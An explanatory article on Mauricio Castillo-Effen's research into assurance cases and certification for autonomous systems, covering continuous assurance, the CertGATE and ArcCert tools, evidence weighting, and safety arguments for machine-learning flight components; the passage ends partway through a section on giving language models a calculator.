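# Mauricio Castillo-Effen on assuring autonomous systems and organizing AI safety workshops

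## Who is Mauricio Castillo-Effen, and what does it mean to assure an autonomous system?

Mauricio Castillo-Effen is an electrical engineer who studies how to justify confidence in autonomous systems, machines that make some of their own decisions while operating. He is a Fellow at Lockheed Martin Advanced Technology Laboratories, a research arm of the American defense company. The company's *Advanced Technology Laboratories* page lists autonomy, robotics, artificial intelligence and hypersonics among the center's fields. According to the biography printed with Castillo-Effen and Traub's *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* (2026), he leads the center's research area in Trustworthy AI and Autonomy, and his team works on putting complex decision-making into "high-criticality applications", where a wrong decision can kill people or wreck an aircraft.

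Mauricio Castillo-Effen works mostly on assurance, the engineering term for building justified confidence that a particular system is fit for a particular job. Whoever makes that judgment needs better evidence than the developer's word. Assurance is related to the problem of making systems behave well, which is the focus of much AI safety research. He has also helped organize SafeAI and AISafety, two workshop series that run alongside large AI conferences. Most of his own views are in slides for talks, and the slides for his *Assurance Cases as Knowledge Graphs* (2024) carry a notice that the opinions are his and not Lockheed Martin's.

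### Career

He earned his first degree at the University of Applied Sciences of Hannover, his master's at the University of San Simón in Bolivia with TU Delft, and his doctorate at the University of South Florida in 2007. All three are in electrical engineering, and the first two focused on controls, the mathematics of keeping a physical system doing what its operator wants.

Castillo-Effen's early papers are about machines that must work with poor information. In *Wireless sensor networks for flash-flood alerting* (2004), he, Quintela and colleagues described a concept for a warning system in the Andean region of Venezuela, with a network of wireless sensors that would monitor the terrain and track a flood as it developed. His doctoral research was on how devices in such a network can work out their positions by measuring their distances from one another. A journal paper on the same subject,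 Castillo-Effen, Labrador and colleagues' *Probabilistic Estimation Algorithm for Cooperative Localization in Wireless Sensor Networks*, adapted a standard estimation method, the particle filter, to devices with very little computing power and energy. A particle filter keeps many guesses about a position and reweights them as measurements arrive.

He was also one of eight graduate students on a US Army project at South Florida that teamed small unmanned helicopters with ground robots. According to the final report, Valavanis's *Collaborative Autonomous Unmanned Aerial – Ground Vehicle Systems for Field Operations* (2008), the project built and tested four ground vehicles and one helicopter. The project's publications include a 2006 paper, co-authored by Castillo-Effen, on a simplified controller for small unmanned helicopters in gentle flight.

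He then went into industry. An undated biography from PRECISE, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, describes him as working at General Electric's Global Research Center, on a team that wanted to streamline the development and certification of safety-critical systems. He also taught as an adjunct at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and a visiting professor at Universidad Privada Boliviana. Patent Leaderboard's *Mauricio Castillo-Effen* page credits him with 22 US patents between 2013 and 2020, 21 of them General Electric's. The earliest concern air traffic management, and many later ones concern drones and robots that inspect industrial equipment.

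Two pieces of work from his years at General Electric foreshadow what he does now. One is ASSERT, a set of software tools presented in *Flight Critical Software and Systems Development Using ASSERT* (2017), which Castillo-Effen co-wrote with Siu, Moitra and colleagues. An engineer writes requirements in a formal language, and the tools analyze them and generate tests from them. The team demonstrated parts of ASSERT on an autonomous aerial inspection system. The other, discussed below, is a patent on planning missions for teams of autonomous vehicles, a subject very close to his later firefighting example.

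By May 2022 he was an Associate Fellow at Lockheed Martin, according to the biography for his talk *Automated Evidence Generation for Continuous Certification*. Over two decades he has led or contributed to research programs funded by DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the Department of Homeland Security.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

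The computer scientist John Rushby gives perhaps the clearest account of what assurance is for. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), he breaks "the system will do what we want" into four claims:

1. The requirements match what the customer intends.
2. The assumptions describe the world correctly.
3. The specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions.
4. The implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

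Nobody can be certain that all four claims are true, so assurance means providing good reasons for confidence in them. Engineers call checking the first two validation (is this the right system?) and checking the last two verification (did we build it right?). The distinction matters a good deal for autonomy because a team can prove that its code meets a specification even when that specification is based on wrong assumptions about the weather.

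An assurance case is a "set of auditable claims, arguments, and evidence" showing that a system can satisfy particular requirements, according to a standard definition quoted by Khakzad and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*. The claims form a hierarchy. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that the lower claims draw on concrete evidence and then serve as evidence for the claims above them. An assurance case whose top claim is about safety is called a safety case. There are also security cases and reliability cases.

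Castillo-Effen's 2024 slides contain a toy version. The top claim is "The system is secure." Two smaller claims support it: that the system uses strong encryption, and that it has passed all security tests. Results from a test suite are the evidence for the second claim. Nothing supports the first claim yet, so it is marked "undeveloped".

Someone who received only the test report would see a pass. Someone reading the case sees the pass and the hole next to it. A suspicious reader would keep going and ask why these two claims would be enough even if both were true, since a system with excellent encryption can still ship with a default password. The reply to that reader is the argument, the part of an assurance case that a pile of test results lacks. (The toy example doesn't have much of one either.)

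The suspicious reader could be any of the parties listed in Castillo-Effen's slides: designers, developers, testers, the official who authorizes the system's use, the customer's program executive, the operators and society at large. They need different things from an assurance case. For an autonomous warehouse fleet, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) distinguishes the manufacturer's top claim, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use, from the claim of the company running the fleet, that it is acceptably safe for the concrete use on the company's own premises. The second claim can fail even if the first holds. For a person who must make a go/no-go decision, Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, reduces the reading to two questions, how confident the person is in a claim and how that confidence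 affects the decision.

### What certification adds

Certification is the official form of that decision. An authority judges the material that assurance produces and rules that the system meets the standards for its use. Military and government programs have a similar step, called the authority to operate.

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. Rushby counts 71 objectives in it for which a developer may have to produce evidence. Level A software, whose failure could bring down the aircraft, must satisfy all 71, and people independent of the developers must do the assurance work for 33 of them. Level B software, whose failure would be hazardous but not catastrophic, must satisfy 69 objectives, 21 of which require the same independence.

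Sources disagree about how DO-178C relates to assurance cases. Khakzad and colleagues and *LLMs as Judges* both list it among the standards that promote them. Rushby places it in the older tradition, in which the standard itself specifies the evidence that developers must produce. His account is more detailed and probably more reliable. He adds that DO-178C deals only with the third and fourth of his claims. It leaves others to judge whether the requirements were sensible and whether the designers' assumptions about the world are correct.

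The people making these judgments sometimes work for the developer. Castillo-Effen's co-author Stephen Traub is a certification specialist at Lockheed Martin who has spent 25 years as a Designated Engineering Representative, with power to approve software on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Traub has led about 100 reviews and audits of software teams at the company and its suppliers. Much of Castillo-Effen's recent work aims to make such reviews easier. His projects include CertGATE, a workbench for generating evidence, and ArcCert, a tool suite that Lockheed Martin has piloted against DO-178 and the military airworthiness handbook Mil-Hdbk-516.

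### Why testing cannot carry the load alone

Flight testing alone cannot show that an aircraft is safe enough. US guidance treats a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour as an aid to judging whether a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", and a single aircraft would need more than 100,000 years to log a billion hours.

Rushby's model shows what the rest of assurance contributes. Let $p_{nf}$ be an assessor's confidence that the system has no faults, where a fault is any breach of the four claims. Let $p_{F|f}$ be the chance that a system with a fault fails on a given use. A system without faults cannot fail, so the chance of failure on one use is

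$$p_{fd} = p_{F|f} \times (1 - p_{nf})$$

Early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that every protection system was faulty, which sets $p_{nf}$ to zero. They typically relied on extensive random testing to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. Rushby points out that if they had accepted 90% confidence from other assurance work that a system was fault-free, tests showing a failure rate below one in 100 would have supported the same one-in-1,000 figure.

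For an aircraft type, what counts is the chance of getting through a whole operational life of $n$ flights without failure:

$$p_{srv}(n) = p_{nf} + (1 - p_{nf}) \times (1 - p_{F|f})^n$$

The second term shrinks toward zero as the number of flights, $n$, grows, and $n$ may be between a hundred million and a billion. The first term doesn't change. If the assurance work justifies 90% confidence that there are no faults, the chance of a failure-free life is at least 90%, however long that life is.

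Ninety percent is still not good enough across an industry, because one aircraft type in ten would have a fault. Building on earlier statistical work, Rushby argues that a record of failure-free flights adds useful confidence if it is more than about a tenth of the number of flights to be predicted. A thousand test flights would then support a prediction for somewhat fewer than ten thousand flights. Those might be the first months of a small fleet, whose record would then support a prediction for the next few months of a larger one. Rushby thinks this explains, after the fact, why aircraft certification has worked.

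The method depends on the next period of flying being similar to the last. Rushby likewise says that assurance requires both the system and its environment to be predictable, and he describes his own ideas for systems that lack this predictability as speculation.

### A wildfire

Castillo-Effen's 2024 example lacks both. He asks his audience to imagine crewed and uncrewed aircraft fighting a wildfire together, and lists what somebody would have to assure. The example is well chosen, though it describes a problem rather than a working system.

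Each fire is, in his words, "unique and rapidly evolving", so engineers must specify and verify correct behavior for conditions nobody has seen. The difficulty therefore lies in Rushby's first two claims, which DO-178C does not cover. A thousand good flights over last year's fires are weaker evidence about how the system will handle a new fire than a thousand airline flights are about the next airline flight. Castillo-Effen also expects the system itself to change, as customers assemble capabilities "just-in-time" from several vendors to suit each mission.

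The team is also mixed, and its combined sensing, endurance, agility and payload must be enough for the job. Testing each aircraft separately can't establish this. If the only drone that can see through smoke leaves to refuel, every remaining aircraft still passes all its tests, but the claim that the team can do the job is no longer supported.

The commander must also be able to govern the whole system. Castillo-Effen, Johnson and Durling's *Method and system for mission planning via formal verification and supervisory controller synthesis* (2019), the General Electric patent, describes an earlier attempt at this. A mission commander states requirements, in ordinary language if necessary, and software turns them into formal ones. The software gives each vehicle a role and generates a plan in the form of an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, so the vehicles can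 react to events rather than follow a fixed sequence. It also writes "contracts" between vehicles. If vehicle A depends on a message from vehicle B and the message doesn't come, the broken contract can trigger a switch to a different plan.

The inventors conceded that people "may be reluctant to trust" plans without a full script, and their main answer was formal verification. The software checks candidate plans against every situation in its models, including hostile behavior if someone has modeled it. Passing this check is strong evidence that a plan works in the modeled situations, but weaker evidence that it will work in a real fire, where something unmodeled may happen. This approach also means that the commander does most of the governing before takeoff. An assurance case for the wildfire team would need further claims about what happens in the air, such as that the commander can tell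 what the team is doing and that an order to break off reaches every aircraft in time.

### Assurance as the reduction of uncertainty

Prototyping, analysis, simulation and testing are part of the design work, while calibration and mission rehearsal come later, closer to use. Castillo-Effen describes what all this work accomplishes in the title of a 2024 slide, "Assurance as Uncertainty Reduction". In his slides for the 2022 talk, he calls the uncertainty that remains the "assurance deficit".

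He names four sources of the uncertainty. Some features may be missing from the implementation. The system may have flaws, faults or bugs. The world may violate a design assumption, for example if the wind over a fire is stronger than the engineers planned for. Somebody may also attack the system's computers. Oddly, the list omits requirements that were wrong from the start, which Rushby's four claims cover. For firefighting, that could be the largest source, and Castillo-Effen's own wildfire slide begins with the difficulty of specifying what the team should do.

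Castillo-Effen's goal of reducing uncertainty is also less demanding than Rushby's standard, which is an argument so thorough that no new information could change the verdict. Castillo-Effen accepts arguments that suggest a claim holds, without proving it, and that leave a decision-maker better able to weigh benefit against risk. This seems the only workable standard for a fire that is already burning, because the alternative to sending an imperfectly understood team may be sending nobody. But it gives more responsibility to the decision-maker, who has to know how large the remaining deficit is.

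That deficit can grow after release. A system already has its bugs and missing features when it ships, but an assumption can be violated or a new kind of attack can appear later, even if no one changes the code. According to the 2022 slides, certification in current practice is infrequent and takes arduous manual work, and what operators learn in the field does not get back to the people who design and develop the system.

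## How does he propose to keep an assurance case current as a system changes?

Castillo-Effen wants software to regenerate the evidence, and the argument built on it, each time the system changes. Engineers who do this by hand tend to fall behind. After a new release, the case still describes the old one, and nobody can say which parts still hold. Castillo-Effen calls this "assurance rot" on a 2024 slide. The slide is about continuously evaluating a system's assurance for a specific mission, which he says people want to do but can't with today's assurance cases.

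A case can rot without anyone touching it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give an example about a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test has passed. Suppose the evidence that the oracle works is that engineers validated it extensively on the previous version of the system. That sounds strong. But then the requirements change a little. One way to weigh a piece of evidence is to compare $p$, the chance of seeing it if the claim is true, with $q$, the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

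$$\text{weight} = \frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The old validation results would be equally likely whether or not the oracle judges the new requirements correctly, so their score is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this evidence is worthless unless somebody knows more about the oracle and the requirements.

To notice that evidence is out of date, a reviewer has to know what it assumed. Castillo-Effen complains that assurance engineers often fail to record these assumptions, and that the results vary widely in content and format from tool to tool and user to user. The files are also stored in different places with no links between them. An older paper, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, likewise found that assumptions in existing safety cases were often implicit, so engineers could not rely on a repeatable analysis of what a change would affect. With machine learning, a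 claim can also become false when a component degrades. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, call this common for learning-enabled components. They used a tool-integration framework to build and maintain a case for an automated parking system.

### Continuous assurance

Castillo-Effen says developers now spend a long cycle building one large capability meant to handle "all foreseeable conditions". He proposes running assurance in parallel with DevOps, the software practice of joining development and operation in a loop of small, frequent releases. Each release would add a little capability, assurance would focus on the operation planned for that release, and officials would keep revisiting the authority to operate.

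He insists that this approach also requires changing the size of what developers deliver, so it is more than old-style assurance attached to an automated build pipeline. This seems right, because "the drone can survey grassland in light wind" is a much easier claim to support, and to support again next month, than "the drone can fight wildfires".

Operation then becomes a source of evidence, which Castillo-Effen sorts into known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Engineers of a firefighting drone might expect its battery to last forty minutes, and each flight adds evidence that it does. They might be unsure how well its camera works in smoke, and could find out from flights. They might not think to check whether hot updrafts distort the altimeter's readings until a drone climbs for no apparent reason, which gives the developers feedback.

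The updraft is the most valuable of these discoveries and the hardest to automate, because a pipeline can log an unusual climb but a person has to recognize that it is unusual. Flying to learn also means flying with known gaps, and Castillo-Effen's slides include no rule for how large a gap an official should accept.

### CertGATE, step by step

CertGATE, his team's research workbench, automates the part of this that he considers most open to automation. Capturing requirements and assessing risk take a lot of human judgment. Generating evidence takes less, although he concedes that people still do much of the work of preparing inputs, especially for formal verification tools. The workflow in his 2022 slides has seven steps:

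1. Engineers write down how a technique produces evidence, as an argument pattern with blanks in it. They also wrap the tool that carries out the technique as a plug-in.
2. They define a workflow and choose its inputs, such as requirements, models and source code.
3. CertGATE fills in the blanks, which turns the pattern into an argument about this particular system.
4. It translates the argument into instructions in the Evidence Generation Language, a small special-purpose language with a prototype in Python. An instruction might generate tests, run them, or measure how much of the code they exercise.
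5. It executes the instructions.
6. It connects the resulting files to the argument.
7. It packages everything as an evidential assurance case fragment.

The argument exists before the tests run and determines which ones are needed, so the reason for each test is on record from the start. The finished fragment holds a claim, its argument and its evidence, the context and assumptions under which they hold, and a measure of how sufficient the evidence is. CertGATE stores the fragment in SACM, a standard data model for assurance cases, so that other programs can read it.

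Fragments are also meant to save work when only part of a system changes. Suppose a drone gets a new camera, and an existing fragment assumes that the drone weighs less than two kilograms. If that's still true, the fragment remains valid; otherwise, CertGATE can run the same recipe again. But this depends on someone having listed the right assumptions. If the camera also shifts the drone's center of gravity and no one listed an assumption about balance, the fragment will still appear valid.

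Other teams have had similar ideas. *DesCert (2022)* describes plug-ins that set up evidence-generating tools and run them when the code changes. The aim is to let engineers maintain the argument as the software evolves.

A harder problem is that a system can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes a risk assessment of a new US missile defense system. The assessment found so many ways the system could inadvertently launch a missile that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of those scenarios, every component was operating exactly as intended, so even a library of excellent fragments about components would have missed them. Castillo-Effen knows of the problem, as his *AI-enabled Rapid Intelligent Systems Engineering* (2024) reproduces a definition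 of complexity under which a system's properties disappear when engineers analyze its components in isolation. Fragments can also include claims about interactions, but an engineer has to think of those interactions first.

### A drone and a fence

The worked example in the 2022 slides concerns PX4, an autopilot for drones. The requirement is that the drone never leaves a permitted area, the geofence. In temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about what must hold over time, this is

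$$\square\,(P \in G)$$

where $P$ is the drone's position, $G$ is the area inside the fence and the box means "always". A plug-in for search-based testing flies the autopilot in simulation. It varies the shape of the fence, the takeoff and landing points, the drone's speed, and the direction and speed of the wind.

Each flight gets a score called robustness, written $\rho$. For this requirement it is natural to read the score as the drone's smallest margin from the fence at any moment of the flight:

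$$\rho = \min_t \, d(P(t), G)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the fence, positive inside and negative outside. The numbers below are invented to show how a search might use $d$.

| Simulated flight | Drone speed | Wind toward the fence | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 m/s | 2 m/s | 14 m |
| 2 | 10 m/s | 2 m/s | 9 m |
| 3 | 10 m/s | 8 m/s | 3 m |
| 4 | 12 m/s | 10 m/s | −1 m |

The first three flights would look identical if the only results were "pass" or "fail". The scores show that speed and wind both reduce the margin, so the search increases both and finds a violation on the fourth flight. This gives the developers a bug to fix and the exact conditions that trigger it.

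Suppose the search runs 500 flights and the lowest score is 0.8 meters. This doesn't prove that the drone stays inside the fence. The search tried only 500 of an enormous number of combinations, and it may have settled on one bad region and missed a worse one, perhaps in a narrow corner of an odd-shaped fence. The simulator may also be wrong about how the real drone handles, and the search doesn't test what happens when the GPS receiver fails.

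Nor do 500 passes translate into a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby note that random tests can support a reliability figure if they follow the pattern of real use, and a search deliberately doesn't. What it does give is evidence that discriminates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sound autopilot always passes, and a faulty one has a 50% chance of slipping through 500 ordinary flights but only a 10% chance of slipping through 500 flights chosen to break it. The formula for weighing evidence gives the ordinary flights about 0.33 and the search about 0.82. (Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting actual numbers in, and prefer "low", "medium" and "high".)

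A drone that never takes off also satisfies this requirement if it is parked inside the fence, and CertGATE would package that result. Someone has to add a requirement that the drone reach its destination.

### Assurance cases as data

In his 2024 slides, Castillo-Effen proposes assembling the fragments into a digital assurance case, which is structured data that machines can store, search and transform. He contrasts it with cases that people edit as diagrams or text, which he calls "Toulmin-inspired" after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In those, he says, constructing, evaluating and presenting the case are mixed together and cut off from generating the evidence. He would separate these four tasks so that each could use the tool that suits it best. A diagram would become one view of the data, and a reviewer and a mission commander could each have a different view.

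Machines could then query an assurance case, as he shows with a toy example about a secure system. The first query checks whether every subclaim has evidence and returns "False". The second searches for subclaims marked as undeveloped and returns "SC001", the label of the claim that the system uses strong encryption. Such queries would be a great help in a case with thousands of claims, where a gap is harder to see than in a diagram with three boxes. Castillo-Effen proposes an Assurance Case Query Language for them, which would sit between the certification expert and general database languages such as SQL.

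The queries check less than they appear to, though. The first checks only that the list of evidence isn't empty, so a report of failed security tests would satisfy it. The second reads a status label without verifying that it's accurate. Neither determines whether strong encryption and passed tests would be enough to make the system secure.

Castillo-Effen argues for storing the case as a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. Much of the surrounding information already consists of such relations, such as which test covers which requirement and which version of the code it ran on. A graph can incorporate the old documents and code that most real projects start with, and it can define what each term refers to. Companies in other industries also already pay to improve the technology. Language models could then let people question the case in ordinary language.

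The best reason to keep an assurance case in a graph may be that the case goes out of date as the system changes. When code is replaced, engineers need to know which claims depend on tests of the old code. Those claims are hard to find in a folder of PDFs, but a program can find them in a graph by following links. GE Aerospace and Galois took the same approach with their tool RACK, which, according to *Vanderbilt ISIS's Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*, pulls evidence from requirements tools, code repositories and build systems into one graph that users can query. Castillo-Effen was modest about his own progress in 2024, comparing it on his closing slide to starting to explore the amenities of a ski resort.

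### Should the argument be deductive?

An argument step is deductive if the subclaims guarantee the claim above them, and inductive if they only support it. Castillo-Effen chooses inductive arguments for digital assurance cases, and lists striving for "deductive validity" among the habits of the older kind. Bloomfield and Rushby take nearly the opposite view, saying that steps in current practice are often inductive and that this is a weakness. The two sides therefore also disagree about what engineers do now.

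Bloomfield and Rushby think deductive steps leave doubts "nowhere to hide". In the earlier example of the secure system, encryption and passed tests suggest security. To make the step deductive, they would require a further claim, roughly that security depends only on these things, and evidence for it. That claim is plainly false here, and the engineer finds this out by having to write it down.

This does not make the top claim certain. If the steps are deductive and the subclaims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each claim that rests directly on evidence. With twenty such claims at 95% each, confidence in the top claim is about 36%.

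Castillo-Effen would presumably point to the wildfire, where no one can show that a list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this by accepting inductive steps early in development, and later if there is no alternative, as long as the gap is visible. They suggest marking the gap with a dummy claim that amounts to "something missing here" and has no evidence under it.

That device would work very well in a digital assurance case, because a query for unsupported claims would return the dummy along with SC001. The same query would miss an inductive step that had no such marker. So Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument here, and Castillo-Effen should like the reason, since he can keep tolerating incomplete arguments and still record where each one is incomplete.

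### Can automation resist wishful thinking?

Leveson's objection is more basic, because she doubts that people should argue for safety at all. She says that people can always find a way to argue that a system is safe and produce evidence for it. Because of confirmation bias, those who set out to show safety will notice whatever supports it. She concludes that certification should not rest on such arguments. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) limits the term "safety case" to a document that argues why the system is safe.

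Leveson's main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. She says that the accident investigation put primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases (2025)* quotes the investigation report's author, Charles Haddon-Cave, calling the Nimrod's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and saying that it missed the key dangers. But the quoted passages condemn one safety case and ask for cases that manage risk, which is a narrower complaint than Leveson's. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the charge that developers produce safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry.

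Castillo-Effen lists confirmation bias among the errors that engineers make, and CertGATE's geofence search helps counter it by looking for conditions that make the drone fail. The search has no stake in the result and doesn't get tired after 400 flights. This answers Leveson's objection, but only within the requirement and ranges that the search is given.

But people choose the requirement and the ranges, and those people generally want the drone to pass. Leveson adds that flawed requirements usually cause software-related accidents, and no amount of searching for violations of the wrong requirement will help. More evidence could even make things worse. *DARPA's Automated Rapid Certification Of Software* page warns that the amount of evidence can already overwhelm human experts and lead to superficial evaluations.

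A better response would be to automate the search for defeaters, Bloomfield and Rushby's term for reasons to reject part of a case. They want developers to search for defeaters systematically and record them, and they suggest having a separate team build a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP (2024)* proposes using a reasoning engine to analyze the meaning of cases written by their method. The CertGATE workflow has no comparable step, and each of its patterns begins with a claim that somebody hopes to support.

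### ArcCert and the missing numbers

Lockheed Martin has put these ideas to work in a tool suite called ArcCert. Castillo-Effen and Traub reported on it at the High Confidence Software and Systems conference, scheduled for May 11–13, 2026, in Annapolis, Maryland. ArcCert runs from the start of a program, alongside the software pipelines of the company's aeronautics business. It takes in the files those pipelines produce and gradually builds digital assurance cases from them, to avoid a rush of paperwork at the end.

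They write in their abstract that the work began "under the auspices of DARPA" but don't name a program. It is very likely ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification Of Software), which aims to automate the evaluation of assurance evidence so that certifiers can quickly decide whether a system's risk is acceptable. According to the *Military & Aerospace Electronics* article "Researchers ask industry for new test and measurement to determine system risk", ARCOS has four technical areas: evidence generation, evidence curation, assurance generation and quantitative assessment. In his 2022 slides, Castillo-Effen divides the field in almost the same way and points out the similarity.

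The pilots covered certification against standards such as DO-178 and Mil-Hdbk-516. Castillo-Effen and Traub say ArcCert took in files "largely automatically", built assurance cases and showed progress toward certification in real time. Users reported spending less time and effort on preparation and working better with the certification authorities. Teams are also exploring its use in cybersecurity and systems engineering.

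The abstract gives no figures for the hours saved or the number of projects involved, and no comparison with projects that didn't use the tool. The reported time savings are plausible, since collecting documents by hand is slow and computers are good at it. But they are savings in preparing for a review, reported by two people presenting their own company's tool. They don't show whether reviewers then caught more or fewer problems, which matters more for an aircraft.

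## What does he say about relying on machine learning and language models?

Castillo-Effen and Traub write that they are introducing artificial intelligence "as an enabler" of certification work. Engineers use this kind of AI as a tool, but AI can also fly the aircraft. Castillo-Effen separates the two uses in his slides from May 2024. One question is how to write requirements for a system that contains generative AI, design it and test it. The other is whether generative AI is useful in systems engineering, the work of turning a customer's needs into a functioning system, and how to limit its weaknesses there.

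Nearly everything after that slide is about AI that helps with desk work. This is a reasonable place to start, since a colleague may have weeks to find an AI assistant's mistake, while a pilot may have half a second to notice a flight controller's. But it leaves the harder problem of AI that acts in real time mostly to other people.

### A neural network in turbulence

Castillo-Effen imagines a user asking a digital assurance case about the risks of using a neural network for flight control in turbulence. He doesn't give an answer, and a good one would be hard to put together.

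With ordinary flight software, engineers trace each piece of code back to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Neither technique works on a neural network, which gets its behavior from training examples. In slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace (2023), the presenters explain that no layer, neuron or weight represents a design choice engineers could trace to a requirement. Tests also reach 100% coverage of a network too easily, they add, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from that figure about how the network handles conditions such as turbulence.

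Nobody can write a complete specification of turbulence, so the training data has to stand in for one. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), traditional machine learning has assumed that inputs always come from a single, unchanging distribution. That assumption fails if a network trained on flights over farmland is used over a wildfire, where the air is different.

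Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, offer a way to put numbers on this for classifiers. They estimate the chance of an error on a random input from two things: how often each kind of input occurs in real use, and how robust the network is on inputs of that kind. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{error}) = \sum_i w_i\, e_i$$

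where $w_i$ is the share of inputs that are of kind $i$ and $e_i$ is the error rate on them. The same arithmetic works for a flight controller. The numbers below are invented.

| Turbulence | Bad responses per gust | Share of gusts on a routine patrol | Share of gusts over a wildfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.01% | 95% | 60% |
| Moderate | 0.1% | 4.9% | 35% |
| Severe | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |

The controller mishandles about one gust in 4,100 on patrol and about one in 185 over the fire, even though the network is unchanged. Severe gusts account for most of the mishandled gusts over the fire, and the developers probably have the least data on them.

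Castillo-Effen and nine co-authors make a similar diagnosis in *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Le Goues, Elbaum and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report. They say that the "contracts" between learned components and the conventional parts around them are typically weak. A contract here is a promise that other parts can rely on, such as a limit on how fast the controller will move the elevator. They also say that existing methods for analyzing the inside of a network don't scale to a whole system.

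One way around this is to let the network fly under supervision. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a monitor that switches from a learned component to a safe alternative when it detects unsafe behavior. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, all of which can be conventional software. In turbulence, the switch is hard to time. If the monitor waits until the aircraft is nearly upside down, the backup may be unable to recover, and if it switches at every bump, the network is of little use.

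### What happens when the search finds nothing?

Part-X may be the closest Castillo-Effen's technical papers come to this problem. It is an algorithm for search-based testing, the technique behind CertGATE's geofence example. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) ask what an engineer may conclude when such a search finds no failure. Their algorithm splits the space of possible test inputs into regions, runs simulations in each, and fits a statistical model to predict the robustness score at untested points. It labels each region safe, violating or undecided, and keeps working on the undecided ones. It then estimates the share of the input space in which the system breaks its requirement.

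They tested Part-X on a simplified model of the F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system. The aircraft had to stay above zero altitude for 15 seconds, and the search varied its initial roll, pitch and yaw. Starting from 2,300 feet, Part-X found crashes in all 50 of its runs and estimated that about 0.07% of the input space was unsafe. From 2,338.4 feet, it found crashes in four runs, while uniform random sampling found none. From 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a crash, but Part-X still estimated the unsafe share at about three in a million, with an upper bound of about nine in a million.

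A certifier can do more with "at most nine in a million" than with "we looked and found nothing". Like the geofence result, though, it isn't a failure rate. (The work also settles a small question about funding: DARPA's ARCOS program paid for it.)

Part-X doesn't require knowledge of a system's internal workings, so an engineer could use it to test a neural network. But the F-16 problem had three inputs, and a network that flies using camera images has at least one input per pixel. Pedrielli and colleagues left higher-dimensional problems and systems with randomness for later work. Castillo-Effen also co-authored a paper with Speranzon, Debrunner and colleagues (2023) on challenge problems for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

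### Safety cases for learned components

A detailed method for arguing that a learned component is safe already existed when he gave his 2024 talks. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Engineers finish each stage by filling in an argument pattern with the evidence they have produced. If they find a problem during verification, they may have to go back to the data or even the requirements.

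Their example of a driverless car shows what the requirements stage involves. The initial requirement is that when the car is 50 meters from a crossing, the object detector must identify pedestrians in their correct positions. Nobody can train or test a network directly against that sentence, so the engineers turn it into a rule that no box the network draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. A network that draws no boxes would satisfy this rule, just as a parked drone satisfies the geofence requirement, so there must also be a limit on how many pedestrians the network may miss.

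AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system and explicitly assumes that they are correct. It focuses on networks that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before deployment. A turbulence controller might instead learn by trial and error in a simulator, and Hawkins and colleagues say only that their guidance "may also benefit" such systems. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) have since published a journal version of the method, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

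AMLAS complements Castillo-Effen's work fairly well. He writes a lot about how to store an argument and keep it current, but little about what the argument for a neural network should contain. AMLAS supplies much of that content as patterns with blanks, the form CertGATE takes as input.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at the Australian science agency CSIRO move further from conventional engineering. They reviewed 112 studies and built templates for safety cases about AI, including generative models. Developers often discover what such a model can do only after training it. If there is no agreed right answer to test against, they argue instead that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. A supplier can also update the model without telling the company that relies on it.

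They propose regenerating claims and evidence as the system changes, which is close to continuous assurance. However, their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, which is very different from an aircraft. The "no worse than before" argument would apply to an aircraft if someone had good records of how human pilots handle the same turbulence. It would be little use for a mixed firefighting team that has no predecessor.

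### Giving the model a calculator

Castillo-Effen uses an addition problem to illustrate a simple rule for the AI that engineers use in their work. In the first version, a language model is asked for 17,489 + 12,384 and returns 29,871. In the second, the model only translates the question into a command, `add(17489, 12384)`, and passes it to a solver, which returns the correct 29,873. The example is well chosen because the wrong answer is off by only two and looks plausible.

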